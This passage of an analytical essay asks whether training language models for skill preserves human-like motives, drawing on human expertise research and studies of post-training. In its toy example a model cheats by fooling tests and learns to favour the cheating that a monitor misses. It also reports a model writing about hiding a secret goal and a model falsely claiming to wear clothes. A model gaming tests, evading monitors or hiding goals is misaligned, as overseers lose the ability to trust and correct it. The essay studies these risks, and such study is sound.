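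Reinforcement learning gives a language model something a little like a steering system. A program scores the model's attempts and stays the same while the model changes, just as the brainstem mostly stays the same while someone learns chess. The brainstem rewards company and approval, which keeps pulling people back towards ordinary human wants. The program instead rewards results such as valid proofs and passed tests, so training pushes the model towards whatever gets a high score. This training doesn't reinforce the kindness that the model picked up in pretraining unless developers design it to.

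### Values built from simple rewards

Byrnes focuses on where rewards come from, while Pope and Turner's shard theory is more about what people learn from them. In this theory, human values consist of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in particular circumstances.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile, which sets off a reward in the brain. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. This creates a "friendship-shard", which nudges the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

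If values are like this, an expert might gain a great skill without losing old values. Studying endgames mostly strengthens the thoughts that occur during that study. The friendship-shard isn't active then, so it has little chance to change. Old values are in danger when pursuing the skill overlaps with friendship. If someone wins prizes by lying to friends, for example, the reward also strengthens a way of thinking about friends.

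Shard theorists think that genes supply only crude rewards because the genome can't easily refer to a learned concept. For example, the concept of death probably involves different neurons in different people, and a young child may not have it at all, so genes can't directly connect "the death neurons" to a fear circuit. If people have a natural fear of death, it must develop through simpler reactions and learning.

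Pope thinks language models learn in a broadly similar way to people. He told the AXRP podcast that most of a person's thinking ability comes from learning to predict what they will sense, with a smaller amount of reinforcement that directs it. A language model first learns to predict text and then gets some reinforcement.

He also thinks values affect which plans people come up with, as well as how they choose between them. When people imagine getting someone's mother out of a burning building, they think of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her corpse into the street. A language model could plausibly learn values that work this way from text. Bostock's friendly robot is a similar case, since it was unlikely to think of kicking the baby.

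Pope admitted that the brain's rewards operate throughout life, whereas developers have usually pretrained a language model first and applied reinforcement afterwards. He described a method that builds human preferences into pretraining, which he thought made the process more like human development.

### Are human values heritable?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Much of his case concerns heritability, which is the share of the variation among people that goes along with genetic differences:

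heritability = genetic variation ÷ total variation

If the heritability of a value is 0.5 in some population, half of the variation in that value across the population goes along with genetic differences. It doesn't mean that half of each person's value comes from genes.

A drive can therefore be entirely innate and have almost no heritability. Nearly everyone has genes for ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is very low. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Personality*, a summary of Tooby and Cosmides's work, says more generally that adaptations have low heritability. Heritable differences in religiousness, for example, would still be compatible with a shared human nature. Genes may just help explain how much weight people give to things they can all care about.

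Miller argued that values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise from childhood to adulthood. He thought shard theory predicts the opposite, because if genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience shapes the rest, genetic differences should matter less as people get older. He added that brain scans show genetic influences throughout the brain, including the cortex.

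His other objection was that the argument about concepts would also rule out the evolution of hearts and retinas. Genes have no access to the finished organs, but evolution produced them anyway because variants that worked better became more common. He thought evolution may have produced complicated values in the same way.

Defenders of shard theory said they had never meant that genes don't matter. One guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. He said the theory concerns how genes affect values and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability.

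Byrnes, who shares some of the theory's premises, explained why heritability might rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate rewards make her likely to find authoritarian politics appealing. If she never hears an authoritarian argument as a child, she won't hold authoritarian views then. As an adult she will meet more people and read more, so she is more likely to come across those views and like them. Similarly, a child with the right temperament for chess may show no sign of it until someone introduces them to the game.

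He also thinks innate rewards are simpler than the desires people build from them, though not exactly simple. He likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, but there can't be a separate gene for each. He guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the brain's reward system, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants.

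These replies answer most of the argument from heritability. Miller's point about hearts and retinas is harder to dismiss, because evolution may have found indirect ways to build specific values. This matters for AI because developers might get something like human kindness from fairly simple training if a few crude rewards are enough to produce it in people. But if kindness depends on thousands of lines of inherited instructions, a program that checks proofs is a very poor substitute for them.

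Miller also suspects that much of the brain's reward circuitry resists outside influence, because other people would exploit any easy way to change what someone wants. A language model has no comparable protection from its developers, whose training methods are designed to change it.

### Other people

A grandmaster's opponents care about the quality of the moves, but few other people do. Children want attention, friends expect honesty, and waiters resent rudeness from a genius as much as from anyone else. Throughout experts' careers, other people reward and punish them for conduct that has nothing to do with their skill.

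Other people also influence what experts want to become. Pope imagines a pill that would make someone better at one programming language than at another. Most programmers would happily take it, but they would refuse one that made them worse people. He thinks this is partly because people give each other feedback about which preferences to have. If so, experts learn from others to protect their character while they improve their skills.

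Psychologists disagree about why people respond to social pressure. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews list several rival explanations, including reinforcement learning and special adaptations for following norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms and motives specialised for norms, and gives culture a larger role. Her view is more encouraging for AI, since the text that models learn from contains a lot of culture. If she is wrong, a model may learn the rules without the inherited motives that make people want to follow them.

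Developers provide a partial substitute for social life by asking people to rate a model's answers for honesty or helpfulness and then training the model on the ratings. But Asterisk notes that current models don't learn continuously, so a user's anger usually doesn't change them. And during weeks of training on mathematics, nobody makes social demands on the model.

### A toy example

An example with made-up numbers shows how these causes could lead a person and a model to opposite choices. A learner can't solve a programming task honestly. Giving up earns 0 units of task reward, and cheating by fooling the tests earns 1. For a person, cheating also brings 2 units of felt disapproval from imagining what colleagues would think.

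The person's total for cheating is 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than giving up, so the habit of cheating weakens. A learner trained only on the outcome gets +1 for cheating, so the habit strengthens. Both may have started with the same mild reluctance to cheat.

Disapproval doesn't always follow cheating. If it follows a fraction p of the cheating, the average total is 1 − 2p, which is above zero when p is less than a half. A person whose friends and heroes all cheat may feel no shame, and might even feel proud. So the mechanism that keeps most experts fairly honest could make an expert surrounded by cheats less honest.

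Developers don't have to train on outcomes alone. They also reward honesty and good character, so the second learner is an extreme case. Suppose they subtract 2 from the reward whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. The same formula applies, with p as the share of cheating that the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 80%, the average reward for cheating is −0.6 and the habit weakens, but if it catches 30%, the average is +0.4 and the habit strengthens.

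The average can also mislead. If the monitor always catches one kind of cheating and always misses another, the first earns −1 and the second +1, so the model may learn to switch to the second, much as Byrnes's robot learned to want people to notice its good behaviour. A person finds it harder to escape an imagined critic, because the critic knows everything the person knows.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope advises against rewarding AI systems for bad actions. One reader worried that this assumes the people training them want them to behave well. Even developers who do want that must recognise bad actions to avoid rewarding them. But if honesty training makes a model unlikely to try cheating, there will be few successful cheats for later training to reward.

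A language model therefore has at least a partial counterpart to each of the causes that keep experts' drives human:

| Cause | In people | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | Almost everyone inherits the same basic drives | Pretraining on text by people who have those drives |
| Continuing innate reward | The hypothalamus and brainstem reward food, company and approval throughout life | Scores and ratings that developers choose, mostly during training |
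| Values learned in context | Many kinds of reward build values in many situations | Habits from pretraining and reinforcement, probably the closest match |
| Social life | Family, friends and strangers react to an expert's conduct every day | Training that rewards honesty and character |

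## Do skill and motivation develop separately in a human life?

Skill and motivation mostly develop together in a human life. A child who enjoys chess plays more of it, gets better, starts winning, and then enjoys it more. By the time she is a grandmaster, she has spent fifteen years improving at chess while also growing up, so her values were still forming as she built her skill.

The argument from human experts has a serious problem because a person's skill and motives can develop together. Developers train skill into a language model that already has a persona, so the hopeful conclusion depends on the persona surviving that training. A grandmaster doesn't develop in that order. Her motives may be ordinary because training didn't change them, or because she formed them during training, among parents, coaches and rivals with ordinary motives of their own. Training may also change some people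 for the worse, and if they tend to give up, the experts we meet will mostly be the ones it suited.

### How interest steers skill

The psychologist Ellen Winner, who studies gifted children, says they have a "rage to master". They draw or do sums for hours without anyone asking them to, and are hard to stop. Winner relied heavily on case studies, so we can't tell how many children with the same rage never became very good at anything. But her account suggests that in many prodigies a strong motive appears very early and drives much of their practice.

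*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) provides better evidence that motives steer skill. The study followed 677 people who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. At that age, they also took the Study of Values, a questionnaire about six kinds of concern: theoretical (discovering the truth), economic (usefulness), aesthetic, social (love of other people), political (influence and power) and religious.

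The researchers combined each person's abilities and values into two weighted sums, one for a mathematical and scientific profile and one for a verbal and humanistic profile. They took the weights from *Assessing Vocational Preferences Among Gifted Adolescents Adds Incremental Validity to Abilities* (1999), in which Achter, Lubinski and colleagues had chosen them to predict what kind of degree gifted teenagers would have ten years later. In that study, mathematical and verbal ability accounted for 10% of the variation in what people studied, and preferences accounted for another 13%.

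By age 50, about 12% of the 677 had become eminent, for example as full professors at research universities, senior executives or distinguished judges. The old weights still distinguished those eminent in science and technology from those eminent in the humanities and social sciences, or in fields such as law and business. This was a fair test because nobody had adjusted the weights to fit the careers. Among 605 graduate students at top science and engineering departments, the same weights also helped to distinguish the 20% who became eminent scientists and engineers from the rest.

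In *Gifted kids turn 50* (Brasher, 2019), Bernstein gives an example of how values matter alongside ability. A teenager with great mathematical ability, strong theoretical values and weak social and religious ones was much more likely to excel in a university laboratory. An equally able teenager who cared more about money and people was more likely to start something like a software company. The two would have very different skills by age 50, partly because of what they valued at 13.

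The questionnaire ranks a person's values against each other, so it can't measure how strongly they hold any one of them. The six scores always add up to 240, so they average 40. Someone who cares passionately about all six things gets 40 for each, and so does someone who barely cares about any of them. A teenager who scores 60 for theoretical values has only 180 points left for the other five, an average of 36. A budding physicist's low social score may therefore mean only that she loves physics.

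This limitation also affects seemingly direct evidence for preservation. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity* that gifted 13-year-olds' answers to questionnaires about interests and values were impressively stable over 15 to 20 years, during which many of them acquired advanced skills. But stability here means that people kept their rank relative to each other. If everyone's concern for others fell by the same amount, their ranks would not change, and if all their values weakened together, a test whose scores always add up to 240 would not detect it.

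By age 13, these teenagers were already far better at mathematics or reading than most people their age, and their early success may have helped form the interests they reported.

### Who becomes a leading scientist?

In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (2020), McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow followed 714 students who were in the first two years of a doctorate at top American science and engineering departments. Twenty-five years later, 152 (21%) had become leaders in their field. Most were tenured professors at major research universities, but other ways to qualify included holding at least 20 patents or a senior post in government.

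The leaders had scored no higher than the others on the standard entrance exam for graduate school. This doesn't show that ability stops mattering at this level, because the exam was too easy for these students. The average mark in the quantitative part was 742 out of 800, and about 30% of the men had full marks.

The leaders' values had also been much like everyone else's, except that the men who became leaders had scored higher for theoretical values. The clearest differences were in how much people worked. About three-quarters of the group answered questions about this in their mid-thirties:

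| Hours a week (leaders / others) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actually worked | 56.5 / 49.4 | 51.9 / 46.0 |
| Willing to work in an ideal job | 57.9 / 53.2 | 52.3 / 46.4 |

The gap in hours actually worked was 0.77 standard deviations for the men and 0.50 for the women. A gap of 0.77 means that the average male leader worked longer hours than about 78% of the other men. The gap in willingness to work was about 0.5 for both men and women.

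By their mid-thirties, the future leaders may have been working longer because their careers were going well, but some of the differences already existed in graduate school. The women who became leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study there, compared with 51 for the other women. Study time did not clearly differ among the men, but the future leaders spent about four fewer hours a week on leisure.

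The future leaders also described themselves as more dominant and self-confident. This fits the objection that TIME's interviewer put to Yann LeCun, that people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in charge, even if the urge has little to do with intelligence. Less ominously, the men who became leaders had cared more about having children, and the women had cared more about finding the right person to marry. (McCabe and colleagues made a great many comparisons and warn against relying on any single one.)

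### Twins who practise different amounts

If motives drive practice, identical twins can help show where those motives come from, because they share their genes and usually their home. When one twin practises the piano much more than the other, neither genes nor family background can easily explain any difference between them.

In a 2014 study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins, Miriam Mosing and her colleagues found that genetic differences accounted for much of the variation in how much people practised music. People who practised more were better at distinguishing melodies, rhythms and pitches, but within pairs of identical twins, the one who had practised more did no better than the other. This suggests that practice and this ability go together largely because some of the same genes influence both. A child with a good ear may enjoy practice more, for example.

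*Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills* found something similar for starting age. Identical twins started training about a year and a half apart on average, and the twin who started earlier had no more musical aptitude as an adult.

The twin studies are better evidence about why people practise than about what practice can achieve, so they don't show that practice is useless. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* objects that hearing the difference between two melodies is not the same as performing at a professional level, which very few of the 10,000 twins did. The objection is strong, since nobody could play a violin concerto without practising.

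Practice may also help some people more than others. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* found that the link between practice and musical achievement was stronger in people with more of the gene variants associated with cognitive ability. The deliberate practice theory, as described by Mosing, Verweij and colleagues (2024) in *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory*, instead holds that expertise is essentially accumulated practice and that enough practice bypasses genetic influences. If people with more of these variants do learn more from each hour, they also have more reason to keep practicing.

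Families matter too, and some of a child's apparent passion for music may come from a parent. *The genetic basis of music ability* describes a study of teenage twins in which the environment they shared, such as their home, usually had more influence than genes on their involvement in music, including their interest in a musical career. For performing outside school, the shared environment accounted for 63% of the variation among girls but only 18% among boys. A later Dutch study got contrasting results.

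Interest doesn't always come early. *This Is the Difference Between Child Prodigies and Late Bloomers* (Nautilus, 2026) describes a review of data on 34,000 top adult performers in sport, chess, classical music and science. Only about 10% of the world's top ten young chess players were also in the top ten as adults. The best adults had typically explored several fields before concentrating on one, which the researchers suggest helped them discover where their talents lay. Skill and interest therefore probably guided each other equally in these people.

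A defender of the argument from human experts has a good reply to most of this evidence, which is that the motive that grows along with skill is mainly love of the subject. It wouldn't be surprising if years of mathematics made someone fonder of it, or alarming if a language model came to like proofs. The motives that matter for AI safety are honesty and concern for other people, and the evidence on teenagers and twins has little bearing on them. Research on jobs and training is more relevant.

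### What work and training do to people

In 2003, the psychologist Brent Roberts and two colleagues reported on about 900 New Zealanders whose personalities they had measured at 18 and 26. Personality at 18 predicted what sort of work people ended up doing, and their work also predicted how their personalities changed. A job tended to strengthen the same traits that had led someone to it. Bart Wille and Filip De Fruyt also found influence in both directions when they followed Belgian graduates through the first 15 years of their careers.

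These effects are mostly small, and a job changes much more than a person's skill. A new manager gets a higher salary and people to give orders to, as well as practice at managing. If she becomes more assertive, we can't tell which of these caused it.

Military training is a more worrying example, because it seems to affect how people treat others. In 2012, Joshua Jackson and his colleagues published a study of young German men, who at the time had to choose between military and civilian service. The men who chose the army were already less agreeable at school, but even after allowing for this, the researchers found that the soldiers were less agreeable after training than similar men who had done civilian service. The gap was small, but it was still there five years later, when most of the men had moved on to university or a job.

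I wouldn't blame skill with a rifle for this.

Soldiers also live in barracks, follow orders and train for combat. Many of the men in civilian service worked in hospitals and care homes, which may have made *them* more agreeable. Either way, a temporary setting seems to have had a lasting effect on how these young men dealt with other people.

Economists have argued for decades about whether their subject makes students selfish. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that 60% of economics students betrayed their partner in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma played for money, compared with 39% of other students. A multi-round version of the same game made Jiao and colleagues' language model more selfish. The gap between the two groups of students is large, but selfish people may just be more likely to choose economics.

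Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier checked this at the University of Zurich, where students decided every semester whether to give a small sum to funds for fellow students in need. Business students gave less often than others, but they did so from their first semester, before they had learned any economics, and the gap didn't grow as they studied. In another study, researchers left envelopes of cash in American classrooms, and economics students returned more of them than other students (56% against 31%). So selection probably explains much of the difference in generosity, and some of the difference in the game may come from students thinking that betrayal is the correct answer.

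The military and economics studies together suggest that learning a body of ideas has less effect on people's concern for others than spending months in a setting that rewards different behaviour. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few studies of very different people, but it agrees with the fairness experiments in small societies, where fairness seemed to depend on trading with strangers and not on schooling.

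In *Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being*, Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) followed 1,636 gifted people for over 35 years and found no sign that moving faster through school had damaged their well-being. The study doesn't test whether their values were preserved, since a person can be happy and still care less about others than before.

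### Learning the streets of London

The closest human equivalent to a model trained in stages is an adult who learns a difficult new skill. Trainee London taxi drivers are a good example. To get a licence, they have to learn "the Knowledge", the layout of about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and the locations of thousands of places of interest. Learning it usually takes three or four years.

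Earlier studies compared licensed taxi drivers with other people. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* describes research on the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. The rear part was larger in drivers and the front part was smaller, and both differences were greater in people who had driven for longer. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* found that drivers were better at judging distances between London landmarks but worse at remembering pairs of words. These comparisons couldn't rule out that people with unusual brains were more likely to become taxi drivers.

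Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, therefore tested 79 men at the start of their training and retested the 59 who returned three to four years later, of whom 39 had qualified and 20 had not. They also tested 31 men who never trained. At the start, the three groups were similar in intelligence, memory and brain structure.

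By the end, the rear hippocampus had grown in the men who qualified, but not in the others. Both groups of trainees had become better than the untrained men at judging which landmarks were close together, but the qualified drivers had become worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure half an hour after seeing it. As with reading and faces, gaining a useful skill may have weakened a related ability.

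The men training as London taxi drivers were in their late thirties on average, so they already had adult values when they began. The researchers scanned their brains and tested their memory and intelligence, but don't report measuring their motives. About three years of training changed the men's brains, but we don't know whether it made them more or less patient, honest or kind. There is no obvious reason to think it did, and London taxi drivers seem to want the usual things, though that is a casual observation like the one the argument started with.

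Motives also affected who acquired the skill. The men who qualified trained for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who didn't. If they kept this up throughout, they trained for totals of nearly 6,000 and about 2,600 hours respectively. The men who stopped mostly blamed the time it took, money or family obligations. Very few said that the streets were too hard to remember, though some may not have wanted to admit it. So even in this study, the people who acquired the skill were those willing and able to put other parts of their lives aside for it.

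### How to test preservation in people

A direct test of whether training preserves people's motives would use a lottery to choose among applicants for a demanding, oversubscribed course. Those admitted and those turned away should then start with similar motives. Such a test is realistic, since the Netherlands admitted medical students partly by lottery for many years.

Researchers would measure everyone's values before the training, during it and several years afterwards. They would need people to rate how strongly they care about each value as well as rank the values. They would also need evidence beyond self-reports, such as reports from friends and experiments in which honesty or generosity costs money and nobody is watching. They would need to keep testing people who dropped out, because otherwise the results would describe only the people the training suited.

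The comparison group is essential because people change whether or not they train as surgeons. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared ratings of six characteristics made 63 years apart and found moderate stability for steadiness of mood and conscientiousness in particular. If people who lost the lottery also became less idealistic, a fall in idealism among trainee surgeons would be little evidence that training caused it.

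Ideally, a third group would learn something else in a similar setting, with the same hours, pressure and prizes. If both trained groups changed in the same way, the setting was probably the cause, whereas a change in only one of them would give us reason to suspect the skill.

The study would also have to be large, because preservation predicts *no* change, and a small study can easily miss one. If we compare the average scores of two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the margin of error in standard deviations is roughly

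1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For the 39 qualified drivers and 31 untrained men, this comes to about 0.47. If Woollett and Maguire had compared the two groups' kindness after training and found no difference, the drivers could still have become almost half a standard deviation less kind. With 400 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.14. (Using each person's score from before the training would reduce both figures.)

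### Learning together and learning in stages

People learn skills and values over the same years, but their drives depend on innate reward circuits that learning leaves mostly intact. A language model, by contrast, is trained in stages, so it can have a settled persona before most of its training in mathematics or programming begins. But everything it learns is stored in one set of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so training on proofs adjusts the same set of numbers that makes it polite and honest.

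When skill and values develop together, the values grow to cover each new skill. A child learning chess, for example, also learns that cheating at chess is shameful. A model that learned about honesty mainly from ordinary conversations may not apply it to a strange situation that comes up only in advanced programming. The advantage of developing skill and values separately is that developers can examine a model's values before adding more skill, and stop if the values start to change, which no one can do with a child.

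Skill is less clearly separate from values than from drives. People learn honesty, and the brain probably stores it in the same broad learning system as chess openings. If people's honesty usually survives years of training, separate storage can't be the whole reason. It may matter more that other people keep rewarding honesty.

A model's abilities and values share one set of weights, but that set contains billions of weights, and training on proofs might barely alter the ones that matter most for honesty. Researchers can measure how much it alters them by copying a model, training one copy and leaving the other alone. This gives them a big advantage over psychologists, because the two copies start out more alike than identical twins and they don't have to wait 35 years for the result.

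## Does training a language model for skill leave its human-like motives in place?

Training a language model for skill seems to leave much of its human-like behaviour in place, but it can change how honestly the model behaves and how much weight it gives to people's feelings. Most studies have tested how well the trained models predict people's choices or play a role. Few have come close to measuring values, and fewer still have compared the same model before and after training.

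### Two extremes

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without studying any human games. It was given the rules and played against itself, moving at random at first and learning from who won. Within hours it played chess better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

Najdorf hoped that a relative would read about his exhibition, whereas AlphaZero was trained only to win games. So superhuman skill can exist with or without human motives.

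*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by a version of Anthropic's Claude that had only been through pretraining. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David has to choose between friendship and ambition, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can't write this without some grasp of loyalty and ambition, whether or not it has either motive itself.

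Developers start with a model that can portray many characters like David, then apply the same general kind of training that produced AlphaZero. The hopeful conclusion depends on the trained model still having motives like David's, and preferably better ones.

### The persona selection model

Under the persona selection model, post-training (everything developers do to a language model after pretraining) mostly refines the Assistant, one of the characters the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think this character's traits largely determine how Claude behaves in conversation.

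This account predicts that if training rewards a certain answer, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer, in other situations too. In one experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Bird names and the number of states are logically unrelated, but a person who used those names probably lived in the 19th century.

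Some of Claude's habits are also consistent with human-like traits surviving training. It has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A developer is unlikely to have rewarded such a claim, so it probably came from the human characters in the training text.

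If the persona selection model is right, a trained model's motives should stay human-like in kind, because the characters it draws on come from human writing. But training could still change those motives by moving the Assistant towards one of the many con men or tyrants in that writing. Human writing also contains fictional machines. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover.

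So even a strong version of the persona selection model gives much better support to the survival of familiar kinds of motive than to the survival of honesty or kindness. (Whether familiar motives would be safe in a very capable system is a further problem.)

### Why training might reuse a persona

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to keep using the characters learned in pretraining. One is that post-training may not teach a model much that is fundamentally new. For example, a pretrained model has seen good and bad code and can write either, and post-training gets it to write the good kind. If training mostly selects among abilities the model already has, new motives have little occasion to develop.

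The evidence is mixed on whether post-training only draws out abilities a model already has. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, as we would expect if it does. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

The other reason is that reusing a character is easy. A simulated character can already pursue goals, as David does when he wants a job and works out how to improve his chances. Adapting this ability is probably simpler for training than building a separate goal-seeking system. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which made arms, wings and flippers by modifying the same set of bones. Reuse is also easier because post-training mostly consists of conversations in which a knowledgeable and ethical person could plausibly have written the Assistant's part.

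This second reason seems stronger for ordinary conversation than for the most demanding training. Marks and colleagues suggest that it could weaken if developers trained models to do things no character in human writing does, such as running factories from raw sensor data. Mathematics is in between, because people write proofs, but nobody has described what it is like to attempt the same problem thousands of times and keep only the attempts that passed.

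Developers increased post-training substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues' intuition is that this hasn't made the persona selection model a weaker guide to behaviour. They know Claude well, but they also work for the company that sells it, so their impression is useful but can't replace a measurement. They warn that massively increasing post-training would give models more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona, and they find it plausible that their account will become much less useful.

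One of their tests suggests that post-training can add preferences as well as preserve them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give Claude a probability puzzle, which it likes. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. Claude completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance. So in this case a value appeared during post-training, and it was strong enough to affect text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice.

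### Reasons to doubt that a persona survives

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whether or not the reasoning makes sense to a reader. With enough of it, a language model's chain of thought can become hard for people to follow. Critics argue that this counts against the persona selection model, because a language model that was merely choosing a clever, careful human character should still reason in a way that humans can read. If it doesn't, they say, training must be doing more than choosing among characters.

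Marks and colleagues aren't sure whether their account predicts that a model's reasoning will be readable. It does if the model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thoughts, but the model might instead treat it as private scratch work. I think unreadable reasoning is better evidence about a model's style than about its aims, since a mathematician's scrap paper can be incomprehensible to her colleagues without making them doubt her character. Losing readability would still matter, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the best ways to find out what it is trying to do.

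Byrnes objects that language models stay fairly decent only while they get their abilities mainly from imitating people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he extends his warning about ruthless search to any language model that developers manage to push far beyond human knowledge.

Byrnes defended this view to a commenter with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they invent new sciences, as humanity did. The models would get no outside help in deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would therefore have to judge ideas by what those ideas achieve, and that over the centuries, what they learned this way would dilute what they had learned from people.

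The commenter replied that people also invent things by pursuing results, and their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. The commenter suggested that a model that had picked up something like those instincts by imitation might use them when deciding what to learn next. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today and Joe after a month of studying abstract mathematics, but is bad at imitating the learning that happens in between.

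If he is right, a model imitates human characters well but has no good example of how a character should grow. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* reaches a similar conclusion while accepting the persona selection model for the sake of argument. Pretraining text includes no examples of real superintelligent systems, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate how its persona would behave, and the extrapolation may be wrong.

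These arguments concern training that goes well beyond human examples, so evidence about current models can't refute them. But if post-training gradually dilutes what a model learned from people, we might expect to see signs of it already.

### Do trained models still predict people?

The largest study of this kind, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), does find a sign of such a change. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string was an English word, such as "bloodshed", and another if it was not, such as "bunkpunk".

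The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and measured how much probability it assigned to what the person really did. The score for a response is

−ln(p)

where p is that probability. A model that gave the person's actual choice a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it 25% scores 1.39, so lower is better. They compared pretrained models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with post-trained versions of the same models.

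The post-trained versions were worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason step by step, 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. These are small differences, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew with each generation:

| Generation | Average gap (standard deviations) |
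|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Meanwhile, the pretrained models became better at predicting people. The growing gap therefore means only that post-training now undoes more of what pretraining achieves, not that models as a whole are becoming less like humans.

Post-trained models tend to assign more probability to their top answer, which would lower their scores for predicting people, because people's choices are erratic. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's most probable answer matched the person's. If post-training had only made the probabilities more concentrated, the match rate should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell.

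These results measure how well a model predicts human choices, which is different from having human values. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training for reasoning replaces human biases with correct answers. On the bat-and-ball question, for example, a pretrained model should predict that many people will give the tempting wrong answer, while a model trained on mathematics may favor the correct one.

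By that standard, the Argentine chess players were less human-like than the psychology students, since they got far more of these questions right. That is no reason to think the players had lost their human motives. Some of the gap that Binz and colleagues found may simply result from more correct answers.

The results for different kinds of experiment support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average gap of 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning, and only 0.06 for economic games. Of the three, economic games come closest to testing motives because they often involve sharing and trust. The small gap for games is mildly reassuring, although a selfish model could still accurately predict how generous people will be.

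The study also found that further training can make models *more* human-like. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of these transcripts, was better at predicting people even in experiments unlike those it had seen, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). So whether post-training weakens what a model learned from humans depends on what the training rewards.

### Playing a role after mathematics training

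Binz and colleagues compared finished models, which had usually been through several kinds of post-training, so their results can't isolate the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) isolated that effect by training several copies of one model on school mathematics, each by a different method but with the same training budget. The researchers then tested each copy on mathematics and on how consistently it could stay in character.

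| Further training | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 75.8% | 34.6% | 2.53 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 46.8% | 3.06 |
| The same, with assigned personas | 86.4% | 47.1% | 3.41 |

Outcome-based training improved the model's mathematics but lowered its score for staying in character by about 4%. Training it to imitate written solutions lowered that score by about 21% and also made its mathematics worse. Telling the model to adopt a different persona for each problem made it better than the original at both mathematics and staying in character.

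This experiment tests style, and a model that gets slightly worse at talking like a pirate hasn't necessarily become less honest. The training was also brief by the standards of leading developers. Still, this is one of the few experiments to show what outcome-based training does by itself, and that training damaged role-play less than training on examples did.

Oh and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Suppose a model can approach a problem in several styles. After outcome-based training, the share of its attempts that use a given style is proportional to

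old share × [1 + (k − 1) × μ]

Here μ is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer, and k is a number above 1 that grows as developers let the reward move the model further from where it started. Training makes styles that often succeed more common and those that rarely succeed less common. But if two styles succeed equally often, the bracketed term is the same for both, so training doesn't change their relative shares.

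The formula was meant for styles of reasoning, but we can treat an honest character and a dishonest one as two styles. If they are equally good at proving theorems, then training on theorems should not favour either. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument that training for skill preserves human-like motives, but it is idealised, because in a real model one character's success can change how the others behave.

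### Frankness and tact

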